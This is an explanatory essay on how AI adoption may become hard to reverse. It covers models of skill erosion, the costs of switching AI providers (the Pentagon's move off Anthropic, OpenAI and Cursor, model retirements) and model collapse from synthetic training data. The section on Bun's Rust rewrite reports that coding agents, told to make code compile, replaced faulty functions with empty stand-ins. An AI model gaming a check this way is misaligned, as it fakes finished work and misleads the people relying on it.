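At the slowest rate of erosion Lambiotte tried, the boost had to last about 37 weeks to keep a population on AI, and at the fastest about 11. He counts a population as locked in if most of it still uses AI after 400 time units, or nearly eight years if the unit is a week. Random fluctuations would eventually end the lock-in.

This is hysteresis in adoption, because people keep using the AI tool after its low price ends, while it is still available. If the tool disappeared, everybody would have to practise, and by the skill equation even people who had lost all their skill would return to 0.86 within ten weeks. So in Lambiotte's model, lost skill can be rebuilt, though slowly, and the hysteresis comes from people copying one another and giving up too early.

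### When ending AI use does not restore the ability

The model in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) has hysteresis in the ability itself and involves no imitation. It tracks a single quantity, adaptive capacity, which is the ability of a worker, firm or research team to deal with unfamiliar problems. Capacity grows when people diagnose problems, test alternatives and correct mistakes, and decays when their work becomes routine. AI that supplies the answer at once leaves people less of this exploratory work.

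With *z* for capacity and *x* for exploratory work, both between 0 and 1, Battu's illustrative version is

d*z*/d*t* = 4*xz*²(1 − *z*) − (1 − *x*)*z*.

The first term is rebuilding and the second is decay. Because rebuilding depends on the square of *z*, it becomes very weak when little capacity is left. Suppose an organisation stops using AI and exploratory work returns to its normal level of 0.85. If capacity has fallen to 0.10, it rebuilds at a rate of 0.031 and decays at 0.015, so it recovers. If capacity has fallen to 0.03, it rebuilds at 0.003 and decays at 0.0045, so it keeps declining even though the organisation no longer uses AI. Capacity recovers only if it is above about 0.046 when AI use stops.

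If capacity is below that line, someone has to invest in it directly, for instance through apprenticeships or retraining, until it is back above the line. A temporary change that speeds up rebuilding or slows decay could also work. The hypothetical hospital's training programme had the same kind of threshold.

The dividing line exists because Battu assumes that a weak capability is disproportionately hard to rebuild once mentors, routines and institutional memory have gone. If the exponent on *z* were below 1 instead of 2, recovery would be smooth. The assumption seems reasonable for an organisation whose experts have left, as happened with Fogbank. It fits individuals less well, since people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Even with Battu's numbers, ending AI use would restore an organisation's capacity unless it had already lost about 95% of it.

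### "Irreversibility" in financial markets

In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026), the population consists of investment institutions that trade on AI forecasts, human judgement or a mixture. Their managers feel career pressure because a manager who departs from the common strategy and loses money may also lose their job. When that pressure passes a threshold, the market jumps to widespread use of AI. Human judgement then deteriorates from disuse, so the pressure must fall below a second, lower threshold before the market goes back.

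Meng and Chen call the gap between the thresholds "irreversibility" and compare it to a one-way door. But the second threshold means that the market can return, so they are describing hysteresis. They also derive a finite recovery time for human judgement. In their simulation, the move to AI took about 8 years, and the move back took more than 15 years after career pressure was removed. That may be effectively permanent for a fund manager who retires in ten years, while a regulator with a thirty-year horizon would see a slow and expensive recovery.

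The simulation also supports the idea of a trap less strongly than the equations do, because adoption levelled off at about 40% instead of approaching 100%. Some of the permanence comes from a simplification in the main equation, where reliance on AI makes human judgement less precise and nothing restores the lost precision. In a fuller version, analysts who go back to doing their own monitoring regain it.

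Meng and Chen also acknowledge that analysts may have kept their skills and only stopped attending to things the software handles. In that case, they could start again once it was worthwhile, and the gap between the thresholds would close. The data do not yet distinguish lost skill from reduced attention. Meng and Chen suggest measuring how quickly human forecasts recover when something outside the market interrupts access to AI, as Italy's ban on ChatGPT did.

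### How much depends on the assumptions

Lambiotte did not calibrate his model against data, and Battu says the numbers in the capacity model are not calibrated either. Meng and Chen fitted parts of their model to American market data, but took the rate of skill loss from general research on memory. The figure of 0.32 is therefore not an estimate of anything in a real profession.

The return threshold depends especially on how often people reconsider their way of working. With a relearning rate of 0.2 a week, the rough coin-toss formula gives a threshold of 0.29 if people reconsider weekly, 0.63 if monthly and 0.95 if yearly. The threshold rises because a holdout who sticks with the decision for a year becomes an expert long before reviewing it. With annual reviews and 2% exploration, the range in which both states persist would disappear. Nobody knows which interval is realistic for doctors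 or programmers, and the relearning rate after AI use is also unmeasured.

The result is also sensitive to the assumption that skill can fall to zero. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) independently develops a similar model in which skill cannot fall below a floor. If people always keep at least four-fifths of their skill, that model's equations put the return threshold at about 0.86 under weekly reconsideration, instead of 0.29. The Polish doctors' unassisted detection rate after AI arrived was roughly four-fifths of what it had been. A detection rate is not the same as skill on Lambiotte's scale, and three months may be too short to reveal a floor, but a loss of that size would produce far less hysteresis than a total loss.

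Frigerio and colleagues also include crowding, meaning that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar output. Crowding discourages adoption, and if it is strong enough, skill erosion produces no hysteresis. More varied AI output weakens crowding, and so makes widespread adoption harder to reverse.

When they assumed that people working without AI had the same skill as the population as a whole, both states persisted for benefits between 0.33 and 0.92. When they tracked individuals whose skills changed about as fast as their habits, the range narrowed to 0.79 to 0.96. The average is misleading because people who keep working without AI stay better at it than everyone else, so there are still good examples to copy. Frigerio and colleagues caution that existing experiments have not shown whether short-term effects of AI assistance become lasting losses of skill, which all of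 these models assume.

The models also mostly assume that AI replaces skill. But many tools work better for experts, so AI users who lose skill also lose income. Lambiotte tested this in a version with 2% exploration and mild crowding. Without a bonus for skill, both states persisted over a range of *b* 0.24 wide. The range narrowed to 0.14 when AI users also earned 0.2 for each unit of their own skill, and to 0.05 when they earned 0.4. In Battu's model, using AI builds capacity instead of reducing it if it increases exploratory work, which may happen when a tool offers competing hypotheses and leaves the user to judge them.

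### What an employer or government could do

The people in Lambiotte's model cannot plan. They compare this week's earnings with a colleague's, without considering what they would earn after a month of practice. An employer can estimate those later earnings, and the model's equations suggest that the estimate would often be encouraging.

A hypothetical firm has staff with no unaided skill, who each produce 0.6 units of work a week with an AI tool. It tells everyone to work without the tool. Over the first five weeks each person produces 1.84 units instead of 3, a loss equal to about two weeks of AI-assisted output. By then their skill has reached 0.63, and the few who go back to the tool produce less than those who don't. By the twelfth week the firm has made up the lost output, and it stays ahead after that. The result would be worse if the skill took two years to relearn, or if mistakes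 during the first month could kill someone.

A government or professional body could also pay people to practise. At *b* = 0.6, a bonus of a little over 0.28 for working without AI would lower the tool's relative advantage below the return threshold of 0.32. The payment could stop once most people had regained their skill, since experts do not adopt a tool worth 0.6. Lambiotte suggests training, which would raise the return threshold by speeding up relearning.

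Even a person who plans ahead can end up worse off by going back alone. A fund manager who gives up AI while everyone else uses it takes a career risk that practice does not remove. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) analyses a related case as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating to AI but everyone ends up with lower standards of knowledge. Hila argues that institutional norms can improve the outcome by committing individuals to a higher standard. For financial firms, Meng and Chen propose limits on reliance, compulsory tests in which staff override the software, and quarterly "fire drills". In their simulation, a limit on reliance reduced volatility by 26%, more than any other single measure they tried. The limit was a way to contain the problem, and they did not test whether it could cure it.

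Employers may still do too little to preserve or restore their staff's ability to work without AI. Battu shows that private users will adopt more AI than is best for society if they give less weight than society does to the future value of adaptive capacity. A firm that retrains its staff bears the cost, while some of the benefit goes to whoever hires them next. In Lambiotte's model, returning to work without the tool no longer raises output if the tool's value rises above 1. Any reason to keep the skill would then have to come from something the model leaves out, such as the risk of an outage.

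### What would make the loss irreversible

In the models, if AI use severely erodes skill and people copy their colleagues without looking far ahead, restoring the old price may not restore the old way of working. If capacity is also disproportionately hard to rebuild from a low level, even ending AI use may not be enough. Hysteresis in AI adoption is therefore a coherent possibility, but nobody has yet observed it.

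Irreversibility would require a stronger condition, which in Lambiotte's model is a relearning rate of zero. The return threshold then falls to zero, so no positive benefit from AI is low enough to bring people back to working without it, and training cannot help because practice has no effect. This matches the one-sided case that Palley called irrevocable lock-in. But Lambiotte assumes that practice restores skill, as do Frigerio and colleagues, and Battu assumes that investment does. Their models are therefore not evidence that a real skill can be recovered or that it is permanently lost. Whether it can be recovered depends on whether teachers, records and practice material still exist, which none of the models represents in detail.

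As with Fogbank, a loss that people can eventually reverse may still be irreversible over a shorter period. People who started a two-week outage with no skill would have reached only 0.33 by the end, too little to help anyone who needed expert work during it and could not get it elsewhere.

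## Dependence on AI providers

An organisation that loses its AI supplier can keep using AI if it can buy from another one. The obstacle is usually a switching cost, like the $400,000 that the hypothetical hospital paid to convert its files and renew a licence. Three cases from 2026 give some idea of how hard it is to leave a supplier. The US military had to change suppliers, users of a popular coding tool expected to lose some of their models, and companies running older models had to replace them.

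### What it costs to switch

In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), Paul Klemperer distinguished three kinds of switching costs: transaction costs, the cost of learning to use a new product, and costs that sellers create through contracts. For a company that uses AI, transaction costs include moving data out of the old supplier's systems and integrating the new model with the company's software. Learning costs include retraining staff and rewriting prompts that worked with the old model. The contract may add an exit fee or a minimum term.

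A user gains by moving when the savings, discounted to today's value, exceed the one-off cost. With a cost *K*, a yearly saving *s*, a discount rate *r* and a horizon of *T* years, the condition is

*s*/(1 + *r*) + *s*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *s*/(1 + *r*)^*T* > *K*.

Suppose switching AI providers costs $1 million and saves $300,000 a year. Ignoring discounting, the switch saves $900,000 over three years, which is less than it cost, but $1.5 million over five. At a discount rate of 10%, the five years of savings are worth about $1.14 million today, so the switch still pays for itself. A company that expects to replace the whole system in three years is better off staying with its current provider, though it could leave at any time.

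Switching costs also affect customers who never switch. Over five years, again without discounting, the old supplier can charge this company up to $200,000 a year more than an equally good rival before leaving becomes worthwhile. In *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), Farrell and Klemperer describe how firms commonly offer bargains to win customers and overcharge them later. The early bargain may make up for some of the overcharge.

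The calculation is harder when the benefit of switching depends on how many other users switch. Suppose ten hospitals exchange scans through one supplier's system. Each would save $300,000 a year with a rival, but would lose $50,000 a year for every other hospital it could no longer exchange scans with. A hospital that moves alone therefore loses $450,000 a year to save $300,000. If moving also costs each hospital $1 million, a hospital that moves gains money over five years only if at least eight of the other nine move too. All ten would be better off with the rival, but each has good reason to stay until somebody sets a date for everyone to move.

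### The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic

In 2026 the US government set deadlines for ending its use of Anthropic's technology. Anthropic's model Claude was the first that the military had approved for its classified networks. Anthropic wanted to rule out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them, including the Defense Department, six months to do so, according to CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*. A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave contractors 180 days to stop using it in their defence work and allowed exemptions only for critical missions with no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove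 Anthropic AI technology*.

Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes the early damage. Some staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers stood to lose the agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own) they had built to sift data. The software company Palantir had used Claude's coding tool to build prompts and workflows for Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, and would have to rebuild parts of the platform. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

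The whole move officially took a little over seven months. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90% of it was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, more than a month after its deadline, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael said Maven had moved months earlier, but people quoted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* described Claude as embedded in Maven and said the department was still using the model the week before the announcement.

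Seven months may overstate the time needed to switch, because some staff delayed on purpose. They expected the government to settle with Anthropic and didn't want to waste work on a replacement. The courts gave them some reason to wait. A judge in California sided with Anthropic in August over the wider federal restrictions, and an appeals court didn't uphold the Pentagon's own ban until 25 September, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports.

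The difficulty could also be greater than the seven months suggest, if the department met its obligations by accepting worse tools. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, much faster. An IT contractor told Military Times that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Neither man was neutral. None of these reports gives a total cost or compares the quality of the work before and after.

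The Pentagon's loss was costly to reverse, but a unit that lost its agents in March and received replacements in September would have gone without them during that spring's operations.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought it in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, which was 76 days. Cursor would get none of OpenAI's new models during that period.

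The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, described in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The editor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained the newest ones. Because nobody had to leave, the episode doesn't show how long a forced move would have taken or what it would have cost.

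If OpenAI had left Cursor, users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid OpenAI directly, but only for chat and agent requests, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). Autocomplete, background agents and automations would not have worked that way. Users could also have installed OpenAI's coding extension in the same editor or picked another company's model.

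Most Cursor users might have noticed little when they lost access to OpenAI's models. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said these models served about 5% of user traffic. Truell had an interest in making the loss look small, and an average of 5% could include teams that used only OpenAI's models.

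Anyone who rebuilt their work around another model that autumn spent effort preparing for a cutoff that never came. This was still reasonable, because OpenAI was already withholding new models and nobody outside the talks could know how they would end. Waiting worked out for Cursor users who did nothing, but not for Pentagon staff who expected a settlement.

### When a provider retires a model

Users also have to switch models when a provider retires an old one. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). After that date, a program that calls one of them gets an error. For most programs, changing the model name is enough, though a few settings differ.

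Replacing a model may change a company's bill more than its code. A company that has GPT-5 mini read a billion tokens (short pieces of text) and write 100 million each month pays $450 at list prices. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost $1,500 for the same number of tokens. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna would cost $150 but might not do the job well enough. The company has to test both, and unlike a customer tempted by a rival's price, it can't choose to keep its current model.

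From 1 December 2026, Google sends requests for two retired Gemini 2.5 models to newer models instead of returning an error, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Programs keep running, but their answers, speed and cost change. A hospital that had carefully tested its software with the old model might prefer an error, because staff would notice it immediately.

Some customers had also fine-tuned OpenAI's models, which means training them further on their own examples. Those versions stop working on the same day as the originals. A company that kept its examples can train a new model to sort its letters. But the loss may be irreversible for a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment on the identical model, because customers never receive the model's weights and only OpenAI can make it available again.

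### Cloud customers and the EU Data Act

Cloud computing has a longer record of customers switching providers than AI does. In the final decision of its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. It attributed this to barriers including technical differences between clouds and the fees providers charge for moving data out. A low rate of switching doesn't prove that switching is expensive, since satisfied customers also stay. Switching AI models may be easier than switching clouds, because companies that rent a model often store much less with its supplier than with a cloud provider.

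The European Union has tried to lower these barriers with its Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. Providers of cloud and similar services can require no more than two months' notice from customers who want to leave. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Providers may charge no more than their own costs for switching, and nothing from 12 January 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter duties for custom-built services and for smaller providers with older contracts.

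These rules reduce the costs of data transfer and contracts but do much less about retraining staff or rewriting prompts. The Act also protects providers' trade secrets, so a customer could probably take away the examples it used for fine-tuning but not the resulting model. The Act doesn't name AI models as a category, and whether it covers a particular one depends on whether the service counts as "data processing" as the Act defines it. A right to leave also wouldn't have helped Cursor's users, because their supplier wanted to stop serving them.

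### Whether AI coding will make switching cheaper

Agents may make suppliers harder to leave. A company that only sends questions to a model can often replace it by changing one line of code. But an agent may have instructions, permissions, connections to other software and records of earlier work that are all set up for one supplier's tools. The market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (September 2026) that the market was moving towards closer ties between models and the software that runs them. IDC assumed that OpenAI would go through with the withdrawal, so its main example is now weaker. The agents that Pentagon developers couldn't take with them are better evidence.

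Close ties to a provider are a greater disadvantage when AI improves quickly. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm whose installed system captures only part of any later improvement. If the value of the best available AI rises from 1 to 2, a system that captures 90% of the gain reaches 1.9, and one that captures 20% reaches 1.2. Faster progress can therefore justify delaying full deployment, even as AI becomes more useful. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, presents a model without data on real companies. He calls deployment partly irreversible only in the economic sense.

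AI may also do much of the work of leaving a provider. The best example so far is a change of programming language. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, was written in Zig, and its developers later wanted to move to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors they kept having to fix. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, writes that for a project like Bun the choice of language had until very recently been "a one-way decision". In May 2026 he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 64 copies of the model running at once at the peak. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and says that his team would never have attempted it that way.

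The new version seems to work. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and says Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on the new version since June. The programmer Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs that it was running on the new version.

But Sumner is an interested party, since he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model. He used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet on sale. He also had unusually good conditions. Bun's tests make more than a million checks and are written in a different language from both the old code and the new, so the same tests could be run on both. Sumner had written the original program and watched the work closely. When he told the agents to make the code compile, they began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to change their instructions. An organisation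 with few tests and no expert might have accepted the stand-ins.

The port therefore shows that AI can greatly reduce the cost of rewriting well-tested software. How much that helps someone leave a supplier depends on how much of the cost of moving comes from rewriting software. In the earlier example of a $1 million move, suppose that $800,000 is for rewriting software and AI cuts this by three-quarters. The move then costs $400,000 and pays for itself in 16 months instead of 40. If rewriting software accounts for only $200,000 and the rest is certification and retraining, the same cut leaves a cost of $850,000, which takes 34 months to pay off. The Pentagon's move looks closer to the second case. The quality of an intelligence summary is also hard to test automatically.

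Bun relied on a single AI supplier to change its programming language, and that supplier's model, Fable, later became unavailable for a time. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls had made Fable unavailable when he first asked Sumner about the port. A company that plans to use AI to leave a supplier needs to be sure it won't lose access to the AI at the same time.

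### One provider, several providers, or AI itself

Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading supplier changes so often. The Pentagon now buys from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which makes it less dependent on any one company, but it still depends on this small group.

Having several suppliers helps only if they don't all fail or change their terms at once. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 2% chance of being unavailable in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 8 in a million. A shared cause, such as a government order or a failure at a data centre they all use, might have a 0.5% chance of stopping all three, which is about 600 times higher. If all three raise their prices by the same amount, switching between them saves nothing, even if switching is free. If every supplier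 had insisted on Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon would have had no replacement to buy.

A user could escape this shared dependence by running an open model on its own computers, since no supplier can retire a copy that the user holds. But the user would still depend on AI. To work without it again, the user would need people who can do the job, and those skills may have been lost by then.

Neither the Pentagon's move nor the Cursor dispute tested that. One US official told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. So the Pentagon may have been growing more dependent on AI while it was moving away from Anthropic. In March some of its staff could still search the data in Excel, but switching AI suppliers gives them no practice at doing so.

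## Degraded information and training data

Customers can switch AI providers, but all providers train their models partly on the public web, and AI writes a growing share of it. If new models learn from the output of old ones, errors can build up from one generation to the next, which researchers call *model collapse*. The best-known account, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), says that indiscriminate training on machine-generated content causes "irreversible defects".

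Worries about degraded information cover at least four losses, which differ in whether and how they can be repaired. A developer can retrain a degraded model from data it has kept. People can filter a polluted web or collect new text. Contributors who have left a shared site such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, may not come back. Original material that nobody archived may be lost permanently.

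### How a model loses rare cases

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the mechanism with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and never gets a 2, which happens about one time in six. If they then reweight the die to match those ten rolls, a 2 can never come up again, however many times they roll. Language models also learn from finite samples, so rare cases, such as an unusual disease or a minority dialect, are the most likely to go missing.

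A category that has become rarer without vanishing can still recover by chance. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) counts a rare category as lost when its share drops below a set fraction of its original share, but allows it to recover in later rounds.

The simplest mathematical version starts with a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ² (a measure of spread). The first step is to draw *M* numbers from the curve. The second is to fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. Both steps are then repeated with each new curve.

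Maximum likelihood takes the sample average *x̄* as the new mean and the average squared distance from *x̄* as the new variance. This variance tends to be too small, because *x̄* lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does:

Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² = Σ(*xᵢ* − μ)² − *M*(*x̄* − μ)².

On average, the first term on the right equals *M*σ². The second equals σ², because the average of *M* numbers has a variance of σ²/*M*. Dividing the difference by *M* gives an expected new variance of σ²(1 − 1/*M*). After *n* rounds, the expected variance is

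σ²(1 − 1/*M*)*ⁿ*.

With *M* = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds and 13% after 200. With *M* = 10,000, 99% remains after 100 rounds.

Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M*, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with the corrected formula, because the average across many chains of models can stay constant while a typical chain's variance shrinks. For example, if a chain's variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half each round, the average never changes, but a chain with one rise and one fall ends up with 75% of its original variance. With *M* = 100 and the corrected formula, the median chain keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average constant.

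Collapse is slow when samples are large. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed that the number of training rounds needed for a bell curve's spread to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. They also showed that a word occurring λ times in the original text has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/*k*) chance of surviving *k* rounds. After ten rounds, that is at least 9.5% for a word that occurred once and 99% for a word that occurred fifty times.

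Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, OPT-125m, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

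### Replacing the original data or adding to it

The bell-curve calculation assumes that each generation discards all the data used to train earlier ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's output to the original data. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. When synthetic stories replaced the earlier ones, the models' error on test stories rose with each generation. When synthetic stories were added to the earlier ones instead, the error stayed level or fell.

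Part of the benefit could have come from having more data. To check this, the team ran a version in which the replacement dataset grew as fast as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the originals helped apart from the amount of data. However, the "original" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment is a poor test of whether models lose the variety of human writing.

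*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves a limit on the loss of variance for the bell curve. If the original 100 numbers stay in the pool, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, even if every number added later is synthetic. When each round's numbers replaced the previous ones, it had fallen to 37% after 100 rounds.

Accumulating data limits the error because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool and so moves the fitted curve less. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) explains that the squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations when each new batch replaces the last. If batches of equal size accumulate, the error in the fitted mean grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … and never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first fit.

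A model can lose rare cases even when its error is bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces, and the error kept rising slowly even when data accumulated. The later models still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

### The dispute over realistic conditions

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that much of the alarm about model collapse rests on the assumption that new training data replaces the old, and that this is unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They also found eight different definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers. In one experiment on images, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, which the researchers who ran it called collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that adding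 new data to the old avoids collapse.

Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent. He and his colleagues accept part of the original warning, since they expect models to lose some rare cases, though they don't know how many or how fast. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little text online may be affected earlier and more severely than widely used ones.

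*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic result for a simple linear model. If the synthetic data follow a slightly wrong rule, more data cannot reduce the error below a floor, which rises roughly with the square of the synthetic share. Cutting that share from 10% to 1% would lower the floor about a hundredfold but not remove it. This is compatible with the accumulation result, because an error can stay bounded and still be higher than with only real data.

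Real training resembles accumulation more than replacement. The developers of the open language model *Olmo 3* (2025) took most of their training text from 104 snapshots of the web, dating from 2013 to late 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents before filtering. But developers train on only a filtered selection of these documents. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the theory did not yet cover training on a sample of accumulated data, although the error appeared to stabilise in experiments.

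People also keep producing new writing, which the simplest accumulation models leave out. Turgeman and Tirer include it in their model and assume that developers cannot tell it from machine output. If every new batch contains some fixed share of real data, however small, the fitted curve converges on the true one. It also converges if the real share shrinks towards zero slowly enough. With equal batches, a share proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds, shrinks too fast.

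Convergence in this model is slow, and very slow if most new data are synthetic, so the damage takes a long time to repair. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error in the mean requires about doubling the total number of rounds. If 90% is synthetic, the total must increase about 32-fold.

An individual model that has collapsed does not recover when its developer stops collecting machine-written text. The developer has to train a new one. This is a case of hysteresis, but it is easy to deal with if the original data still exist. If the developer also kept an earlier model's weights, it can go back to them almost immediately. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the leading laboratories already hold large stores of text from before AI writing became common.

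### How much of the web AI has written

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public web archive. In the July 2026 sample, the detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of pages. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35%.

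In samples from before ChatGPT, the same detector flagged about 1% of pages, nearly all of them presumably by mistake. If that error rate still applies and the detector misses no AI-written pages, the true share in July 2026 was about 9%. Any it missed would raise the estimate. According to the methodology Pew Research Center published with the study, the detector and a commercial version from the same company disagreed on 4% of 62,370 pages. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date, so the 35% figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages and may not hold for undated ones.

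AI writing is much more common on commercial sites than on university and government sites. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of pages on American university and government sites. It had flagged about 0.5% of university pages before ChatGPT existed, so perhaps half of the university pages it flags today are mistakes.

Graphite, a search-marketing firm, estimated that AI was the main writer of 49.9% of new English-language articles in early 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. This is higher than Pew's estimate, which covers all kinds of pages rather than only articles. When Graphite tested three detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, they wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% as AI-written. The detector in its previous study had wrongly flagged 4.2%, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web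 yet* (2025). Errors of this size cannot account for a figure near 50%. If AI also wrote about half of training data, that would be about where convergence begins to slow in Turgeman and Tirer's model.

Developers can filter much of the AI-written text out of their training data. Suppose AI wrote 350 of 1,000 new pages, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of human pages. Filtering removes 315 AI pages and about 7 human ones, which cuts the AI share from 35% to about 5%. On these numbers, the pollution is only costly to reverse, and developers pay mostly to run the filter. But if the 7 human pages are in an unusual dialect, the filter itself removes rare cases. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) shows in theory that data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering can each help but can also fail.

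### Contributors who may not return

Filtering training data cannot recover an answer that nobody wrote. A programmer who asks a chatbot for help may never post the question on Stack Overflow, where an expert could have answered it for others to read. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) cites 2023 research that found ChatGPT had reduced human contributions to such sites.

Contributors may not return when people stop relying on chatbots if askers and experts depend heavily on each other. For example, a question-and-answer site might have 1,000 regular experts. People post questions only if at least 500 experts are active, because otherwise answers take too long, and the experts stay only while questions keep coming. A chatbot draws the questions away, and all but 200 experts leave. If the chatbot then shuts down, people find old questions without replies and give up on the site. Its owners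 would have to bring back 300 experts at about the same time to revive it, so the loss shows hysteresis.

The site might recover more easily if people had nowhere else to ask. Some would still post, a few experts would answer, and activity could build up again over a year or two. The loss would then be slow to reverse rather than permanent. Chatbots are still available, so no one has been able to observe whether the site would recover without them.

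*Generative AI and Data Quality* models a more general form of self-correction. In its simulation, cheaper AI first takes over all production. Data quality then falls, AI becomes less useful, and people take back about 30% of the work, which produces new human data. But the model assumes that AI output is only 8% as informative as human output, a figure based partly on experiments in which AI output replaced human data. It also assumes that people keep their skills while AI does the work, although losing them would make it harder to return.

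Some of the missing questions still exist in AI companies' records of conversations. Shumailov and colleagues predicted that data about people's interactions with AI systems would become increasingly valuable. A company with those records can learn what puzzles programmers this year, while a university researcher who used to study Stack Overflow cannot. The loss can therefore be irreversible for the public even if an AI provider loses very little.

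### Lost originals and unknown authors

Common Crawl has archives going back to 2008 and collects a new snapshot about once a month. It captures only publicly accessible pages, so it probably underrepresents sites that require a login or payment. If a forum deletes a discussion before anyone copies it, the loss of the exact text is irreversible.

If a forum discussion is deleted, a developer training a general-purpose model could use thousands of similar discussions instead, but a historian studying that forum could not. For a language with few speakers online, a deleted site could contain much of the written evidence of how people used it.

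Sometimes a text survives without a record of who wrote it. A detector can estimate how many of 10,000 pages AI wrote, but Pew cautions that the detector's result for any one page is not a definitive verdict. The estimate may be good enough for a developer choosing training data, but a court that needs to know who wrote a particular letter would need a draft, a witness or some other evidence. If none survives, there is no way to establish who wrote the letter. This kind of uncertainty can also make people distrust genuine evidence.

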